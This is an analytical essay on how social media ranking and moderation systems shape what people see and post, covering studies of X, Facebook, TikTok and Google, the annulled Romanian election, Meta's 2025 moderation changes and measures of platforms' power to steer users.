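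404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) offers better support. It quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". The company knew that people who replied angrily then saw more such content. Bier said that X had recently multiplied the predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. A former executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product, though he might exaggerate how well the company fixed it.

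### The algorithm's part and the user's

If a woman keeps arguing with posts she hates and sees more of them as a result, both she and the algorithm have contributed. Recording her two feeds at the same moment holds her past behaviour constant, so the difference between them is what the algorithm adds, although it learned what to add from her behaviour. Her behaviour also doesn't prove that she wants to see more of these posts. Participants in Milli's study only slightly preferred the algorithm's choice of tweets overall, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it chose.

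Duskin's accounts avoided the problem by never liking, posting or replying. This isolates the effect of whom an account follows, but it leaves out how a real user's clicks would change her feed. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues kept the user's choices in an audit of YouTube by running automated viewers in pairs. One viewer copied a real person's viewing while the other followed the recommendations. The gap between the two is an estimate of how much the person's own choices matter. Duskin and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which users' preferences mattered more than the algorithm.

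However, preferences can also come from earlier recommendations, as when people in Gauthier's experiment followed activists whom the algorithm had shown them. An audit counts those activists' posts as part of the baseline, so it probably understates the algorithm's long-run influence. Duskin's finding that networks matter thirteen times as much as ranking has the same weakness, because half of the test accounts built their networks from Twitter's suggestions. (In an earlier study, Duskin found that those suggestions produced more politically mixed networks than following retweeted users did, so the influence needn't be polarizing.)

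Audits are good evidence of what ranking adds to a feed on a given day. They can't show how much a reader and a model each contributed to tastes that formed over several years of interaction. To measure that, researchers have to assign feeds at random and follow people for a long time, ideally from the day they join.

### Fake engagement and the Romanian election

A model that learns from engagement can also learn from fake engagement. If hundreds of accounts share and comment on a video within an hour, the model predicts that others will respond too, and the platform shows it to more people. Some of those viewers then respond genuinely. Very active real users can have a similar effect. Ex and colleagues describe research on political discussions on Facebook in 2016, in which the most prolific users got more engagement per post and accounted for so much of the available data that they could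 influence what was recommended to everyone else.

The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated more than 550 fake accounts active on X around the Netherlands' 2025 election. The accounts posed as Dutch users, but people in Nigeria ran at least 225 of them. They sent over 23,000 tweets, mostly retweets of outspoken Dutch users. Among politicians and parties, they most often retweeted Geert Wilders and the party Forum for Democracy. Only X could determine how many more people saw the posts as a result.

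Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over a similar but much larger campaign on December 6, 2024, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who reported no campaign budget and had barely appeared on television, had won the first round in November. His TikTok following grew by 2,500 percent that month.

Romanian and French security services and several independent research groups describe a coordinated campaign. Its organisers used Telegram channels to tell thousands of Romanians to spread messages supporting Georgescu. Participants, probably with the help of bots, posted his hashtags under already popular videos, including those of his rival Elena Lasconi. Influencers made videos that alluded to him without disclosing that the content was political, and accounts supporting him filled the comments.

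Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence also alleged that TikTok had given him an advantage by failing to label his videos as a candidate's. The European Commission soon opened proceedings against TikTok, which denied treating him differently. This allegation concerns the company's own conduct, whereas the coordinated posting could have caused its recommender to promote his videos even if TikTok did not favour him.

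It is less clear who was behind the campaign. The security services blamed a foreign actor and pointed to Russia's history of interference. Georgescu denies organising it. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu.

Nobody has established how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, so the campaign would have needed to bring him about one in six of his 2.1 million votes to put him in the run-off, or fewer if those voters would otherwise have chosen the third-placed candidate. That is conceivable for a little-known candidate in a crowded field, where exposure matters more than it does for someone like Donald Trump. But a surge in followers could mean that the videos persuaded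 people or that people who had heard of him elsewhere looked him up.

TikTok's records could help separate these explanations, because the company knows which views came from recommendations and which from searches, and whether views rose before or after the coordinated posting. But there was no comparable group of Romanians whose TikTok was free of the campaign. The annulment is not evidence that the campaign changed the result, and Ex and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to determine whether it did.

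### What ranking teaches people to post

All of these audits treat the supply of posts as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses a slower effect. As people learn which messages ranking rewards, they change what they post, which gradually changes what everyone can read. Experiments could then find little effect on readers' opinions even if ranking seriously affected public debate.

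An invented example shows how quickly this might happen. Suppose that 20 percent of politicians' posts are attacks, that an attack gets twice as much engagement as any other post, and that each month politicians match each type's share of their posts to its share of the previous month's engagement. Attacks rise to 33 percent of posts after one month, then to 50, 67 and 80 percent. If attacks would get 1.5 times as much engagement even without ranking, because readers enjoy conflict, they would still reach 56 percent after four months. The algorithm is responsible only for the difference between 56 and 80 percent. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, develops a much fuller model of such a loop between users and ranking, in which giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation.

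There is good evidence that attacks earn more engagement. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, who got far more engagement for partisan attacks than for posts about their legislative achievements. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) reports that in a test on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 election, an engagement-based feed amplified moral and emotional content and content about people's own group. But readers' tastes account for part of the reward, since users' lower-quality news posts get more engagement on average than their better ones even on platforms that don't rank posts.

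In a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users, William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that people who had received more likes and retweets for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later. A political scandal could produce the same pattern by making outrage both popular and frequent, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people in total. Positive feedback for outrage led to more of it in those experiments as well. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, were less sensitive to feedback. These results concern likes and retweets, which would also influence what people post on a chronological feed. Ranking strengthens the effect if it shows outraged posts to more people and so brings those posts more likes.

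The most direct testimony about the effect of ranking comes from Facebook, which in 2018 began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative, and blamed the new algorithm.

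This account is valuable because the people who wrote the posts explained why they had changed them. But it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has an obvious motive to blame Facebook for its attacks. A count of the party's posts before and after 2018, compared with its speeches and leaflets, would be more convincing. If the leaflets had become just as negative, the algorithm would be a poor explanation for the change in its posts.

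Meta's later changes could provide a better test. In 2021 it began reducing political content in the feeds of some users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, partly by changing how much comments and likes counted in ranking, and it later extended this to other countries. Researchers could check whether politicians in the first three countries changed what they posted earlier than politicians elsewhere did. The early trials may have reached too few users for politicians to notice. Researchers could also examine posts from around January 2025, when Meta announced that it would stop automatically demoting political content.

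If ranking changes what people post, the chronological feed no longer shows what the platform would be like without an algorithm. Suppose that ranking has led people to write more hostile posts, raising their share of all posts from 20 percent to 50 percent, and that they make up 55 percent of an algorithmic feed. An audit comparing the two feeds would find that the algorithm amplifies hostility by a tenth, even though readers see almost three times as much of it as they did before ranking.

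## Automated moderation and how users adapt to it

Ranking influences what people post by giving some posts a larger audience, while moderation does so by taking the audience away and sometimes telling people that they have broken a rule. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, describe how Facebook moderated violent threats. A classifier gave each comment a score between 0 and 1. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment, warned the author, and suspended repeat offenders for a day.

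The author may then calm down, reword the comment, post less or leave. Each response changes the comments that the platform later receives and uses to train its next classifier. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) compares this cycle to feedback control in engineering, in which a controller observes a system, acts on it and observes the result. But engineers can usually measure what they are trying to control, such as temperature, while a platform knows only about violations that its software, reviewers or users have noticed.

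### What a removed post would have done

If a classifier predicts that a post will lead to violence and the platform removes it before anyone reads it, nobody can know whether the prediction was right. If a company trained its next model only on observed harm, the data would show the most alarming posts as harmless because they had been removed. Companies instead train on reviewers' judgements, which are available for removed posts but record whether a post broke a rule, not what it would have caused.

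Researchers can estimate how many people a removed post would have reached. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. They predicted how many likes, shares and comments each post that disappeared would have received. Posts got 90 percent of their engagement within 30 hours. In normal times the median removal came after 21 hours, so removal prevented only about 21 percent of the expected engagement. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, call this kind of measure "prevented dissemination".

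The figure leaves out posts that Facebook blocked before publication, so it understates what moderation prevents overall. It may also include posts that publishers deleted themselves. Engagement is a rough measure of harm, since a threat that ten people see may do more harm than a rumour that thousands ignore.

### How one threshold changes the next model

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. Its classifier scores 500 posts above 0.9, and 450 of these are violations. Another 600 posts score between 0.7 and 0.9, and half of these are violations. The other 250 violations score below 0.7. The company then raises its removal threshold from 0.7 to 0.9.

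Reviewers label every removed post and every post that users report. Users report 20% of the violations that stay up and 2% of the harmless posts scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,100 | 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 350 | 50 |
| Violations left up | 250 | 550 |
| Labelled posts scored 0.7–0.9 | 600 | 66 |
| Violations among those labelled posts | 50% | 91% |

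The higher threshold cuts mistaken removals by six-sevenths and more than doubles the number of missed violations. It also distorts the training data. Half of the posts in the middle band are still harmless, but reviewers now see hardly any of those harmless posts. A new model trained on the reviewers' labels would classify posts in this band as almost certain violations and might score them above 0.9, in which case the company would start removing them again. Labelling a random sample of posts would prevent this.

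Users can change the error rates too. If they reword a third of the 450 violations that score above 0.9 so that those posts no longer score above 0.9, the platform misses 700 violations instead of 550.

Real classifiers are wrong about a larger share of the posts they flag, because violations are rarer. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. About 0.29 percent were hateful. With the best public classifier for each language, the highest-scoring 3.2 percent of tweets contained roughly half of the hateful ones. If a platform removed that 3.2 percent, about 95 percent of the removals would be mistakes. Many of the tweets removed by mistake would be rude but not hateful, or would only quote hate speech.

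### Deletion and hiding

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Facebook's thresholds to measure how people respond to moderation. A comment just above the deletion threshold is much like one just below it, but Facebook is more likely to delete it. The effect of a deletion is therefore

(change in later behaviour at the threshold) ÷ (change in the probability of deletion at the threshold)

If crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion prevents 0.12 violations on average.

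Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. First-time offenders just below the threshold posted about 13 comments in the next week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 of them. Deletion reduced the number of comments people posted by 4.6 and the number hidden or deleted by 0.12. Violations fell partly because people posted about a third less, but violations per comment also fell by about a quarter. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on the number of comments, while the reduction in violations had grown to 0.19 per person.

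However, the researchers counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted the comment, so someone who had learned to disguise her threats would look reformed. Disguise is a less likely explanation for the result in discussions with 20 or fewer comments, where deleting one comment prevented nearly one later violation on average. Most of that effect remained after the researchers excluded the deleted comment's author. The other participants had received no warning, and Facebook didn't show them that it had deleted anything. They probably behaved better because they had no threat to respond to.

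Human moderators have had a similar effect. On Reddit's debating forum ChangeMyView, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), removing people's comments led them to break fewer rules later but did not otherwise improve their behavior.

Hiding comments on Facebook had no detectable effect, possibly because Facebook tells users when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) gives the same explanation for similar results from two randomised trials of filters on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial covered 100,000 users. One filter acted only after someone had reported a comment, and cut views of offensive comments by 12 percent. The other scored posts as soon as they appeared, and cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent. Neither changed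 how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive content they wrote.

The trials are weaker evidence of how authors respond to filtering than they seem. Nextdoor randomly assigned readers to the filter, so an offensive post still reached readers in the control group, and its author may have noticed nothing. The trials tested whether people who see less offensive content write less of it. Even this test was mild, because fewer than one in a thousand posts people viewed in the second trial were offensive enough to filter.

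### Disguised words and unwritten posts

*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that some TikTok users change the spelling of words such as "lesbian" or "dead" because they worry that the platform will remove or suppress posts containing them. These users may be wrong about what the classifier does. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that, in tests with language models, more heavily disguised wording was harder to detect but also harder to understand.

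When a classifier treats a word as a sign of abuse, harmless users who avoid the word can make it a more reliable sign. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the word and 100 of them are abusive. If half of the harmless users start avoiding it, 550 posts still contain it, and the abusive share rises from 10 to 18 percent. The next classifier will then give the word more weight, which gives more people a reason to avoid it.

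*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models moderation as a game in which users know exactly where the filter's boundary is. Each user has a real view she wants to express, but she gains attention by exaggerating it to fit a trend. She dislikes straying from her real view, and dislikes it more the further she goes. Suppose a user's real view is at 2 on a scale of hostility, and without a filter she would write at 6 to get attention. If the platform blocks everything above 5, she writes at 5, which is closer to what she thinks.

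A filter can therefore make speech more sincere, especially when many posts are near its boundary. But putting the boundary there also stops more people from posting what they wanted to. Ahmadi and colleagues propose capping the share of users restricted in this way, then looking for the filter that reduces exaggeration most within that cap.

If real users could control their scores this precisely, unusually many comments would score just below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro's comparison would then fail, because the comments on either side would come from different kinds of people. Such control seems unlikely because Facebook's users don't see their scores.

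Self-censorship is the hardest response to measure, because an unwritten post leaves no record. Comments drop after a deletion, perhaps partly because people decide not to risk posting harmless ones. People who leave the platform also disappear from the data, so average conduct can improve even if nobody behaves better. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) proposes predicting who will abandon a platform after a moderation decision, and found no earlier work that had tried to predict the outcome of such a decision.

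### A regulator that cannot see the effort

Moderation costs a platform money and engagement, while other people bear most of the harm from what it leaves up. In a model first presented in 2021, Khan and Wright (2022), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, treat this as a principal-agent problem. The principal, a regulator, wants the agent, a platform, to make an effort that the regulator can't fully observe. More effort makes a harmful event such as a riot less likely, but never impossible. If effort e costs c(e), the chance of harm is h(e) and the damage is D, the best effort for society minimises

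c(e) + h(e) × D

Here is an invented example in which a harmful event does $100 million of damage. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Effort | Cost to the platform | Chance of harm | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 5% | 5 | 25 |

An effort of 2 would be best for society, but a platform that pays for none of the damage chooses 0. Under strict liability, the platform pays $100 million whenever the harm occurs, whatever precautions it took. Its costs are then the totals in the last column, so it chooses 2. Khan and Wright consider strict liability impractical for disinformation, because it is hard to prove that particular posts caused a riot or to estimate the damage in advance.

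Under a negligence rule, the regulator sets a required level of effort, audits the platform and fines it if it falls short. If the standard is static, no fine can make the platform exceed it, because extra effort costs money and avoids no penalty. A static standard can work at first, but people who spread disinformation learn to get around any public rule, so the platform can comply with less and less effort.

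An adaptive standard also weakens in quiet times, but public anger raises it after a harmful event. The platform now has a reason to do more than the current standard requires, since this makes a crackdown less likely. Khan and Wright prove that its best strategy is to choose a level of effort and keep to it whenever the standard is lower. They also prove that this level will be too low unless the public overreacts. If a crackdown only raised the standard to 2, a platform already making that effort would not have to do more after one, so it could save money by doing less beforehand.

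Even an overreaction by the regulator may not be enough to make the platform raise its effort from 1 to 2. The increase costs $6 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a crackdown by ten percentage points, so it pays only if a crackdown would cost the platform more than $60 million. A standard of 3 costs $10 million a year more than an effort of 2, so it would have to last more than six years to cost that much. Public anger seldom lasts that long, so in this example the regulator would have to demand an even stricter standard.

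Finally, Khan and Wright consider a robust standard, under which the regulator has the platform's own model and data and can therefore keep up with new disinformation. The regulator still can't set the right level of effort without knowing the platform's costs. If the four levels cost 0, 2, 5 and 9 instead, the totals would be 40, 22, 15 and 14, and the best effort level would be 3.

### Whether platforms can keep up

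The model assumes that the platform can predict harm accurately and retrain quickly enough to cancel out any new form of evasion. Khan and Wright concede that perfect accuracy is unrealistic, and Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold let a public classifier catch most hate without many mistakes. Twitter's private classifiers may have been better, but 80 percent of the hateful tweets in the study were still online five months after posting, and violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest.

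Moderation can also be too slow. Goldstein and colleagues found no meaningful change in Facebook's removals for six days after the Capitol riot. Facebook then began to remove older posts, which prevented less than 1 percent of their expected future engagement.

A platform with poor results may still be able to do better. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewers working through the highest-scoring tweets could prevent 80 percent of engagement with English-language hate for about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. This supports Khan and Wright's view that incentives are the larger problem. But no study described here measures how long a new disguise works before a retrained classifier catches it. If disguises spread faster than platforms can retrain their classifiers, the steady effort that is the model's stable strategy prevents less harm each month.

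### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers, citing alleged bias, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) recounts. Meta also cut back automated enforcement. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it kept searching for illegal and severe violations but relied more on users' reports for the rest. Meta switched off systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. It had estimated that 10 to 20 percent of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, not counting large spam attacks.

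Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and by more than 75 percent by the middle of the year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The Lebanese digital-rights group SMEX objected that a company makes fewer mistakes when it removes less. This seems at least partly right. By mid-2026 about 91 percent of removals on Facebook worldwide were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). An improvement from 85 to 91 percent would cut mistakes by 40 percent if the number of removals stayed the same. For mistakes to fall by 75 percent, removals would also have to fall by more than half. The comparison is rough because it mixes American and global figures.

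Meta reports missed violations as prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Prevalence barely changed in most categories, but it increased for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and from the enforcement report.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
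|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but reviewers changed how they labelled the samples during that time, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the rise is real. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, and that AI could miss the same posts as the AI that removes violations. Enforcement got weaker in some areas, but the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to language models.

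The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that comments that broke Meta's rules on violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and hate speech rose from 6,900 to 30,000. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased in 2025. Both claims could be true, because comments aimed at politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

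Even if the counts are right, they don't show that people became more threatening. Suppose users wrote 7,200 threats in each period, and Meta removed three-quarters of them before the change and none afterwards. The visible number would rise from 1,800 to 7,200 with no change in users' behaviour. A new president also took office that January, which could have changed what people wrote to politicians under any moderation policy.

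The group had predicted that the change could add 277 million harmful posts a year, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. Meta's figures can't show whether that prediction was right. People make hundreds of billions of posts and comments on the two platforms every quarter, so an extra 277 million would be less than 0.04 percent of a year's total. Changes in how reviewers label posts could easily hide a rise that small.

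Elections since then have provided little evidence. In 2025 Meta reported on covert influence operations aimed at Poland and Moldova, which both held national elections that year, but separate teams look for such networks. In a report on the European Union updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) was still evaluating how far the January 2025 changes should apply there, so European elections are a poor test of them. The US midterms of November 2026 were a better test, but no study of the changes' effect on them appears to have come out by early December. Comparing American and European posts from before and after January 2025 would help to separate the effects of the policy from those of world events.

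### Notes in place of fact-checkers

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system developed at X. Users write notes on misleading posts, and the platform displays a note once contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Notes make authors more likely to delete a post, according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), but studies disagree about whether notes reduce a post's spread. One research team estimated a reduction of 61 percent but found no effect on engagement in a later analysis.

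In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 19,854 accounts on X. They followed users for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that never appeared. After a first note, users' output changed by −0.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 2.6). The number of misleading posts, which the researchers identified with a language model rather than X's own decisions, also showed no significant change.

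By contrast, the quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2 percent more after a note (3.6 to 17.2), and may have posted about 8 percent more misleading content. Chuai and colleagues suggest that public correction can make people defensive. Another possible reason is that a note draws attention from critics, and the author argues with them.

Facebook's deletions reduced later violations, but notes on X did not reduce later misleading posts. The two studies cover different offences on different platforms, and the penalties also differ. Facebook deletes the post, warns its author privately and suspends repeat offenders, whereas a note on X leaves the post up and corrects its author in public, which someone who wants an argument may welcome.

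## Measuring a platform's power to steer, and when influence is undue

Platform actions such as deleting a comment or attaching a note to a post each have their own effect on users. A regulator may want to know how much a company could change its users if it took the most effective action available. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of this for antitrust cases. Economists usually judge a firm's power by its prices or market share, but most social networks charge users nothing, and their market is hard to define.

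### The formula

Performative power is

P = largest value, over actions f in F, of the average over users u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population, which could be a platform's viewers or the people who make its videos. F is the set of actions the platform could take at a given moment, such as changing the weights in its ranking formula. The outcome z(u) describes user u as she is now, and z_f(u) describes her as she would be if the platform took action f. The function dist measures the difference between the two as a number, and E averages over chance.

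Suppose the outcome is how many minutes of political video a user watches each day, and the distance is the difference in minutes. A new ranking makes half of the users watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less. Average viewing doesn't change, so an experiment that compared group averages would find no effect. But P is at least ten minutes, because the formula averages the size of each user's change, regardless of direction.

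The result depends heavily on F, the set of actions considered. If F includes shutting the site down, almost any platform has enormous power over viewing time, and the result is useless to a regulator. An investigator has to limit F to actions the company might plausibly take.

A firm's power also limits what it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where P is the firm's power and L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. If P is zero, the firm can't steer people and can only learn what they are like. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

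### A lower bound from one swap

Nobody can test every action in F, but the effect of any one of them gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues use the causal effect of position, which is the change in the probability that people click an item when the platform swaps the items in first and second place. Suppose 2 percent of readers click a post in second place, and 6 percent click it when it is moved to first. If a small change to the ranking scores could make this swap for everyone, the platform's power over clicks is at least 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, or four clicks per hundred readers.

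In one real case, showing a search advertisement in the first slot instead of the second raised its click rate by 0.48 percentage points. That is a small absolute change, but a 21 percent increase over the second slot's usual rate.

The theorem holds only if users do not affect one another. If they do, a swap that researchers test on a few people may have a different effect when everyone sees it. The condition is reasonable for a search engine, whose users rarely see one another's clicks, but it often fails on a social network. A post that everyone sees first collects more likes, which may attract further clicks, but some readers may skip it because friends have already told them about it. The effect of a platform-wide change could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.04, and if it is smaller, 0.04 is no longer a lower bound.

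*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models users who affect one another. The platform chooses whose private signals each user can observe, and users then decide how far to join a collective action. Showing more about "high-type" users, presumably the keenest in a protest, increases participation, and showing more about "low-type" users reduces it. Taken to their extremes, these two choices produce the highest and lowest participation the platform can bring about. Total participation depends on which information circulates, but not on which users receive it.

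### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues also worked out P in a simple model where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a classifier. Suppose a video maker would earn $500 a month if a platform promoted her and $300 from her best alternative. She will put up to $200 worth of effort into meeting the platform's requirements. With no alternative, she would put in up to $500 worth, so a monopoly has the most power.

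Personalisation further increases a platform's power to steer. If everyone faces the same cut-off, people far below it don't try to reach it, and people far above it already pass without changing anything. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can push everyone to their limit.

Competition can remove this power entirely. If two firms offer identical services and people join whichever demands less, neither can demand more than the other, and at equilibrium neither has any power. Similarly, in a classic economics result, two sellers of identical goods compete the price down to cost. But social networks are far from identical, because someone who leaves X also leaves her followers there. Two large networks could therefore each keep a great deal of power over their own users.

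### What happened when researchers reordered search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how a result's position affects clicks in everyday web searches. For five months, 85 people used a browser extension that left some pages of search results unchanged and rearranged others at random. Participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the combination of ads, the box and a one-place demotion reduced clicks on the first result by 66 percent, although only 3.2 percent of the clicks came from such pages.

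Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned its ranking from clicks alone, its own data could therefore confirm several different orders, each of which would be performatively stable. Quality also mattered, since Google's original first result received more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and giving its own a prominent box, and this case prompted the study. To connect clicks on Google with a rival's total traffic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a site that gets 80 percent of its visits through Google, and 70 percent of those while it is among the top two results. They take the 66 percent loss for first place and assume the average loss across both places is a fifth smaller, about 53 percent.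 Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. A site that got only a tenth of its visits through Google would lose less than 4 percent, so a platform's power to steer depends on its reach as well as its control over its own page.

The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. But the Commission had reported a loss of similar size for a two-place demotion in Britain. No comparable figure exists for how far a social network could shift its users' political reading.

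### Estimating steerability without an experiment

Outsiders often can't rearrange a platform's pages, and its ordinary records may contain no similar users who received different recommendations.

In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) define steerability as the difference in average consumption caused by one platform action rather than another. They look for the missing comparison in events that change what people watch. Suppose two groups of users each watch five hours of political video this week, but the second group watched far more than the first last week because of a local scandal. If the platform bases this week's recommendations partly on last week's viewing, it will offer the second group more political videos. Researchers can then attribute any difference in next week's viewing to the recommendations.

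For this to work in general, outside events must disturb viewing in two successive periods, and the platform must respond to the changes. Cheng and colleagues prove that one disturbance is not enough unless the system is linear and the investigator has longer records. They also assume that older viewing affects the future only through current viewing and recommendations, which is doubtful for a feed. Someone who followed new accounts during the scandal would keep seeing those accounts' posts, as people did in Gauthier's experiment on X, and an investigator using this method could mistake that for the effect of new recommendations.

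Cheng and colleagues tried the method on American avocado sales, not on a feed, and treated the price as the "platform action". The trial showed why the assumption is tempting. When they adjusted for nine earlier periods instead of one, about a quarter of the data had histories with no high-price period to compare.

### What performative power leaves out

A platform's measured power is 0.04 whether the post it can move up is a fact-check or a rumour. The formula also leaves out the company's reasons, and a firm that never uses its power can score as high as one that uses it daily. Hardt and colleagues treat high power as a sign of potential harm that deserves investigation, but say it takes further argument to conclude that users were harmed.

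They give that argument for one case. A firm that anticipates people's efforts to qualify can raise its cut-off by the full amount of effort they are willing to make. Someone who only just qualifies has then put in as much effort as acceptance was worth to her.

Power over clicks can also be much larger than power over votes. In an electorate of a million where one voter in five uses the platform, raising a post's click rate by four percentage points brings 8,000 extra clicks. If one click in a thousand changes a vote, the post changes eight votes. A hundred such posts might change 800 if their effects simply added up, which is unlikely. The one-in-a-thousand rate is the least certain of these numbers, and studying clicks alone can't establish it. In the feed experiments, even large changes to what people saw moved their attitudes little or not at all, which is a reason for caution.

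### Five tests of undue influence

The size of an influence on votes may not be enough to determine whether it is undue. Three cases help show what people could mean by "undue". In the first, a forecaster accurately gives a candidate an 87 percent chance of winning, and some of her supporters stay home. In the second, a platform ranks posts purely by predicted engagement. In the third, the owner of another platform quietly has his engineers raise the scores of posts that favour one party.

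**Concealment.** The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. *Machine Manipulation*, a law-journal article by Peters, applies their definition to feeds. The owner's tilt is plainly covert, but the forecast is not, because readers can see the number and know who published it. Peters also counts the engagement feed as covert, since even its engineers often can't explain why it chose one cycling video out of thousands. Requiring that kind of explanation seems too strict, because few newspaper editors could fully explain their choice of photograph. A more useful test would be whether users know the general rule the feed follows, and many users of an engagement feed roughly do.

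False disclosure is worse than no disclosure. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies firms that disclose one model and use another. If a platform said it rewarded original reporting but ranked posts by predicted replies, journalists would work to satisfy a rule the platform didn't use.

**Bypassing judgment.** An accurate forecast gives people a relevant fact, and someone who stays home because the race is not close has used her judgment. But many people take an 87 percent chance of winning to mean a landslide. A publisher who knows this and leaves out the expected vote share is partly relying on that misreading.

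An engagement feed can exploit people's weaknesses without anyone planning it, for example by showing a woman more of the posts she can't resist arguing with. Peters holds that such a system always intends to influence people, because its training rewards it for engagement. That argument fits when a company tries several rankings on its users and keeps the one that raises engagement most. It fits less well when a model is trained only to predict clicks in past records, because that training doesn't reward it for changing anyone. When an owner tilts the feed toward his party, readers can still judge each post they see, but they can't weigh the posts he has pushed out of sight, and they may come to think his party's views are more common than they are.

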